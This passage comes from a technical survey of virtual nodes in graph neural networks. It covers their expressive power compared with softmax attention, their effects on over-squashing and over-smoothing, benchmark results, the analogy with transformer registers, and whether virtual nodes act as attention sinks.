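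The two sums are the same for every $i$, so the virtual node can collect them in one round and broadcast them in the next. Each node then combines them with its own query. The number of layers and their width don't depend on the number of nodes, $n$, but the virtual node does need a long vector. If $\phi$ and the values each have 64 coordinates, it must hold 64 × 65 = 4,160 numbers.

Softmax attention doesn't separate into shared sums like this, and Cai and colleagues give two constructions for it, both of which need more computation. One uses a fixed number of layers whose width grows like $n^d$, where $d$ is the number of input features per node. The bound on this width contains the binomial coefficient $\binom{n+d}{d}$. For 100 nodes, the coefficient is about 177,000 with three features and 47 trillion with ten. Computing the attention directly takes less computation once $d$ exceeds 2.

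The other construction keeps the width fixed but uses about $n$ layers. In each layer, the virtual node selects one node and broadcasts its vector, and every node adds the corresponding terms to its running totals for the softmax numerator and denominator. A last layer divides the numerator by the denominator. This works only if the virtual node can distinguish each node by its features, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

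### One network for graphs of every size

The wide construction needs a different network for each graph size. In *Distinguished in Uniform*, Rosenbluth, Tönshoff and colleagues (2024) required a single network to work for all sizes. They compared virtual nodes with GraphGPS, a graph transformer that combines message passing with attention between all nodes, and proved that each can compute something the other can't.

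A network with a virtual node can output $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. If each node sends a 1, the virtual node can add them up and send $n$ back to every node, and adding up the nodes' copies of $n$ gives $n^2$. A softmax head outputs a weighted average, which doesn't grow with the number of nodes, so even if GraphGPS adds up all the final vectors, the total grows only in proportion to $n$. The virtual node's advantage comes from summing, so a virtual node that averages doesn't have it.

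For the converse, they used graphs with no edges, $l$ nodes of one type and $lr$ of another. Because softmax weights are exponentials, an attention head can produce averages such as

$$\frac{3+2re^{9}}{1+re^{9}} .$$

A virtual node that sums or averages gives the network only polynomials in $l$ and $r$, divided by powers of $1+r$. These can approximate the fraction above but can't equal it. The target function multiplies such fractions by $l$, so once $r$ is large enough, the error grows without limit as $l$ increases.

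Trained networks behaved roughly as the theorems predict. After training on graphs of up to 50 nodes, the virtual-node network computed $n^2$ perfectly on graphs of up to 200 nodes, while GraphGPS quickly became inaccurate beyond 50. On the second function, both networks' errors grew with graph size, but the virtual-node network's errors grew about twice as fast.

### Over-squashing and over-smoothing

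In a graph, over-squashing occurs when information from many nodes has to pass through a few vectors of fixed size. Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Virtual Nodes*, measure the risk by commute time, the expected number of steps a random walk takes to go from node $i$ to node $j$ and back. Let $|E|$ be the number of edges, and let $\lambda_\ell$ and $u_\ell$ be the nonzero eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes its edges. Their result is equivalent to

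$$\tau=2|E|\sum_\ell\frac{(u_\ell(i)-u_\ell(j))^2}{\lambda_\ell},\qquad \tau_{\mathrm{vn}}=2(|E|+n)\sum_\ell\frac{(u_\ell(i)-u_\ell(j))^2}{\lambda_\ell+1}.$$

The virtual node shrinks each term of the sum, especially where $\lambda_\ell$ is small, as is typical of graphs with bottlenecks. But it also adds $n$ edges along which the walk can stray. On the 20-node line, the commute time between the two ends falls from 722 to about 96, while between the neighbouring nodes 1 and 2 it rises from 38 to about 48. The average commute time also rises in a complete graph, where every pair is already joined. Southern and colleagues found that the average usually fell on samples from four datasets of peptides, small molecules and images.

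Two rounds may not be enough even with a shorter route. Southern and colleagues adapt a theorem showing that a network with bounded weights may need at least $\tau/8$ layers to learn some functions that depend on how the features of two nodes interact. For the ends of the line, this bound is about 90 layers without a virtual node and 12 with one.

A virtual node could also counteract a different problem, over-smoothing, which is the graph counterpart of rank collapse. It would do this by giving each node the average of all node vectors to subtract. Cai and colleagues mention this as a benefit, but Southern and colleagues dispute that it explains the success of virtual nodes. In a simplified network without nonlinear functions, they found that virtual nodes don't just reproduce the methods that prevent smoothing, and that smoothing can help when the final output averages all nodes.

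### Equal treatment of distant nodes

When updating node 20, attention can weight node 1 heavily and ignore node 5, but a virtual node that averages can't. Southern and colleagues prove that, with averaging, the same small change to the vector of any node more than two edges from node 20 has the same effect on node 20 after two layers.

To find out how often this matters, they replaced each row of GraphGPS's attention matrix with the average row, so that every node received the same mixture of the others. Its score fell only from 0.653 to 0.650 on a task of predicting peptide function and rose slightly on images of handwritten digits, so for some tasks one vector shared by all nodes works about as well as full attention. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs converted to graphs, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 71.5%. A network with an ordinary virtual node scored 70.3%, but this rose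 to 76.1% when the virtual node averaged the vectors *after* each round of local message passing, so that a node's influence depended on its surroundings.

In the task designed for *Short-Range Oversquashing* (Mishayev et al., 2025), a central node connects $n$ sources to $n$ targets, and each target must output the label of its matching source. Every path from source to target has only two edges, so a virtual node can't shorten it. A transformer that ignored the edges scored 100%, while most message-passing networks got worse as $n$ grew, and adding virtual nodes didn't solve the problem.

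Mishayev and colleagues prove that, for $n$ sources, the central node needs at least $\frac{n}{2b}\log_2\frac n2$ coordinates of $b$ bits in total over all rounds. For 200 sources and 32-bit numbers, this bound is only 21 coordinates, yet most of the networks failed with 1,024. Limited capacity therefore can't fully explain the failures. The researchers suspect that it is hard to learn to pack a large set of vectors into one without distorting them.

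*Escaping Oversquashing* (Marcoccia, 2026) identifies a problem with how targets read the shared vector. If the virtual node adds the same vector to every target, swapping the labels of two sources changes all the targets in the same way, although the two affected targets need different changes. The paper proposes a memory with several rows, in which each source's key determines where it writes and each target's query determines where it reads. Such memories solved this task and a related one on trees of depth up to five, where single pooled virtual nodes of similar or larger size reached about 10.6%.

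Marcoccia also adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, much like a learned sink logit, but uses it to make the length of the output indicate how much evidence there is. An ordinary softmax average is the same whether one source matches a query or ten identical ones do. If the extra term is 1 and each match also adds 1 to the denominator, the output is 50% of that average for one match and 91% for ten.

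### Gains on benchmarks

Higher scores are better in every row of the table. GCN and GatedGCN are two common message-passing networks.

| Task | Network | No virtual node | Virtual node | GraphGPS | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptide function, original settings | GCN | 0.593 | 0.662 | – | Cai and colleagues |
| Peptide function, tuned settings | GCN | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.653 | Rosenbluth and colleagues |
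| Peptide function, tuned settings | GatedGCN | 0.677 | 0.682 | 0.653 | Rosenbluth and colleagues |
| Labelling image regions (PascalVOC-SP) | GatedGCN | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.444 | Rosenbluth and colleagues |
| Labelling image regions (COCO-SP) | GatedGCN | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.388 | Rosenbluth and colleagues |
| Molecules active against HIV | GCN | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.788 | Cai and colleagues |
| Molecular activity (molpcba) | GCN | 0.202 | 0.242 | 0.291 | Cai and colleagues |
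| Molecular activity (molpcba) | GatedGCN | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.291 | Rosenbluth and colleagues |

The measured benefit of a virtual node depends on how well the baseline is tuned. On the peptide data, a virtual node seemed to add seven points to GCN with the original settings, but GCN did better without one when the settings were better tuned. The gains on image regions persist with tuned baselines, and on PascalVOC-SP, GatedGCN with a virtual node matches GraphGPS. Model size can also confound the comparison. On a large set of molecules, a virtual node cut GCN's validation error from 0.138 to 0.115, but the network also grew from 2.0 to 4.9 million parameters.

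Recent designs replace the single virtual node connected to every node in every layer with more selective connections. Karabulut and Baytaş (2025) argue in *Local Virtual Nodes for Alleviating Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks* that global connections disrupt the knowledge encoded in a graph's structure, so they use local virtual nodes instead. In *Learn When and Where to Connect*, Lee and Whang (2026) let virtual nodes appear at different layers and ordinary nodes connect to different numbers of them.

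### How far the analogy with registers goes

A register can't help a transformer by shortening long paths, as a virtual node does on the 20-node line, because full attention already connects every pair of tokens directly. The only part of the virtual-node idea that applies to registers is the shared memory.

Ordinary message passing also lacks the constraint that makes a null token useful. A node adds up its messages, which can all be zero, so it doesn't need somewhere to put unused weight. The success of virtual nodes in these networks is therefore evidence about communication, but provides little evidence about why softmax heads use sinks.

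Adding more virtual nodes also differs from adding more registers. Mishayev and colleagues found that extra central nodes didn't help, because nodes with the same starting vector and neighbours remain identical. Registers start from different learned vectors, so they can take on different roles.

The closest graph counterpart of a register is a virtual node in a network that already has full attention. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (Bismuth, 2026) tested virtual nodes in two such networks on molecules of about 23 atoms and found that they did not clearly improve either one. In GraphGPS, the error was 0.072 without a virtual node and 0.066 with one, a difference within the uncertainty between training runs. In GRIT, a graph transformer without message passing, the error was 0.064 without a virtual node and 0.065 with one.

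### Do virtual nodes become sinks or outliers?

Bismuth also looked for sinks, using the usual threshold of 0.3, and measured the largest share of heads in a layer that had the same node as their sink. With a virtual node, this share rose from 42% to 56% in GraphGPS and from 9% to 10% in GRIT. But the sink in GraphGPS was usually an atom, and the virtual node received the most attention in only 10% of molecules. In those cases, its value vector was about a tenth of the average length, as expected of a no-op. Blocking all attention to the most-attended node in GraphGPS, whether an atom or the virtual node, did no more harm than blocking attention to a random node.

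GraphGPS used the virtual node as its sink when no atom could serve as one. In a ring of identical atoms, the network can't tell the atoms apart, so it must give each the same attention. GraphGPS directed all its attention to the virtual node in this case. A dedicated token can evidently act as a sink in this architecture, but the network doesn't use it in preference to ordinary nodes when they can also serve. In language models, by contrast, a learned key completely replaced the first-token sink.

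Softmax normalization may encourage attention heads to use sinks, but the scoring function affects how easily sinks form. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) reports that earlier graph transformers, including GRIT, all keep softmax and have no gate for each coordinate of the global attention output. GRIT's attention weights therefore sum to one, yet it rarely forms sinks. Replacing its scoring function with the usual dot product raised the sink rate from 9% to 68%. That change also made its predictions much worse, but in two equally accurate versions without information about the graph's structure, the rate was still 21% with GRIT's scoring function and 53% with the dot product. A dot product can grow with the length of a node's vector, whereas GRIT's score levels off, so a long vector attracts little extra attention.

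These results are a weak test of the over-mixing theory. GRIT had fewer sinks when trained on larger graphs, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But a fixed threshold of 0.3 is harder to reach when attention is divided among more nodes, and Bismuth found little over-smoothing for a sink to prevent in these ten-layer networks.

*Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found very large activations in the edge vectors of graph networks, mainly at common bond types such as single and double bonds. Such activations do not always coincide with attention sinks. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) studied language models that read graphs as tokens and found that the graph tokens with the largest activations were often not the ones that received the most attention from the question.

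This work does not examine whether virtual nodes develop outlier norms. Bismuth measured the length of the virtual node's value vector, which can be short even when the node's own vector is very long. Researchers could measure both lengths across layers and repeat the averaging test that others used on registers.
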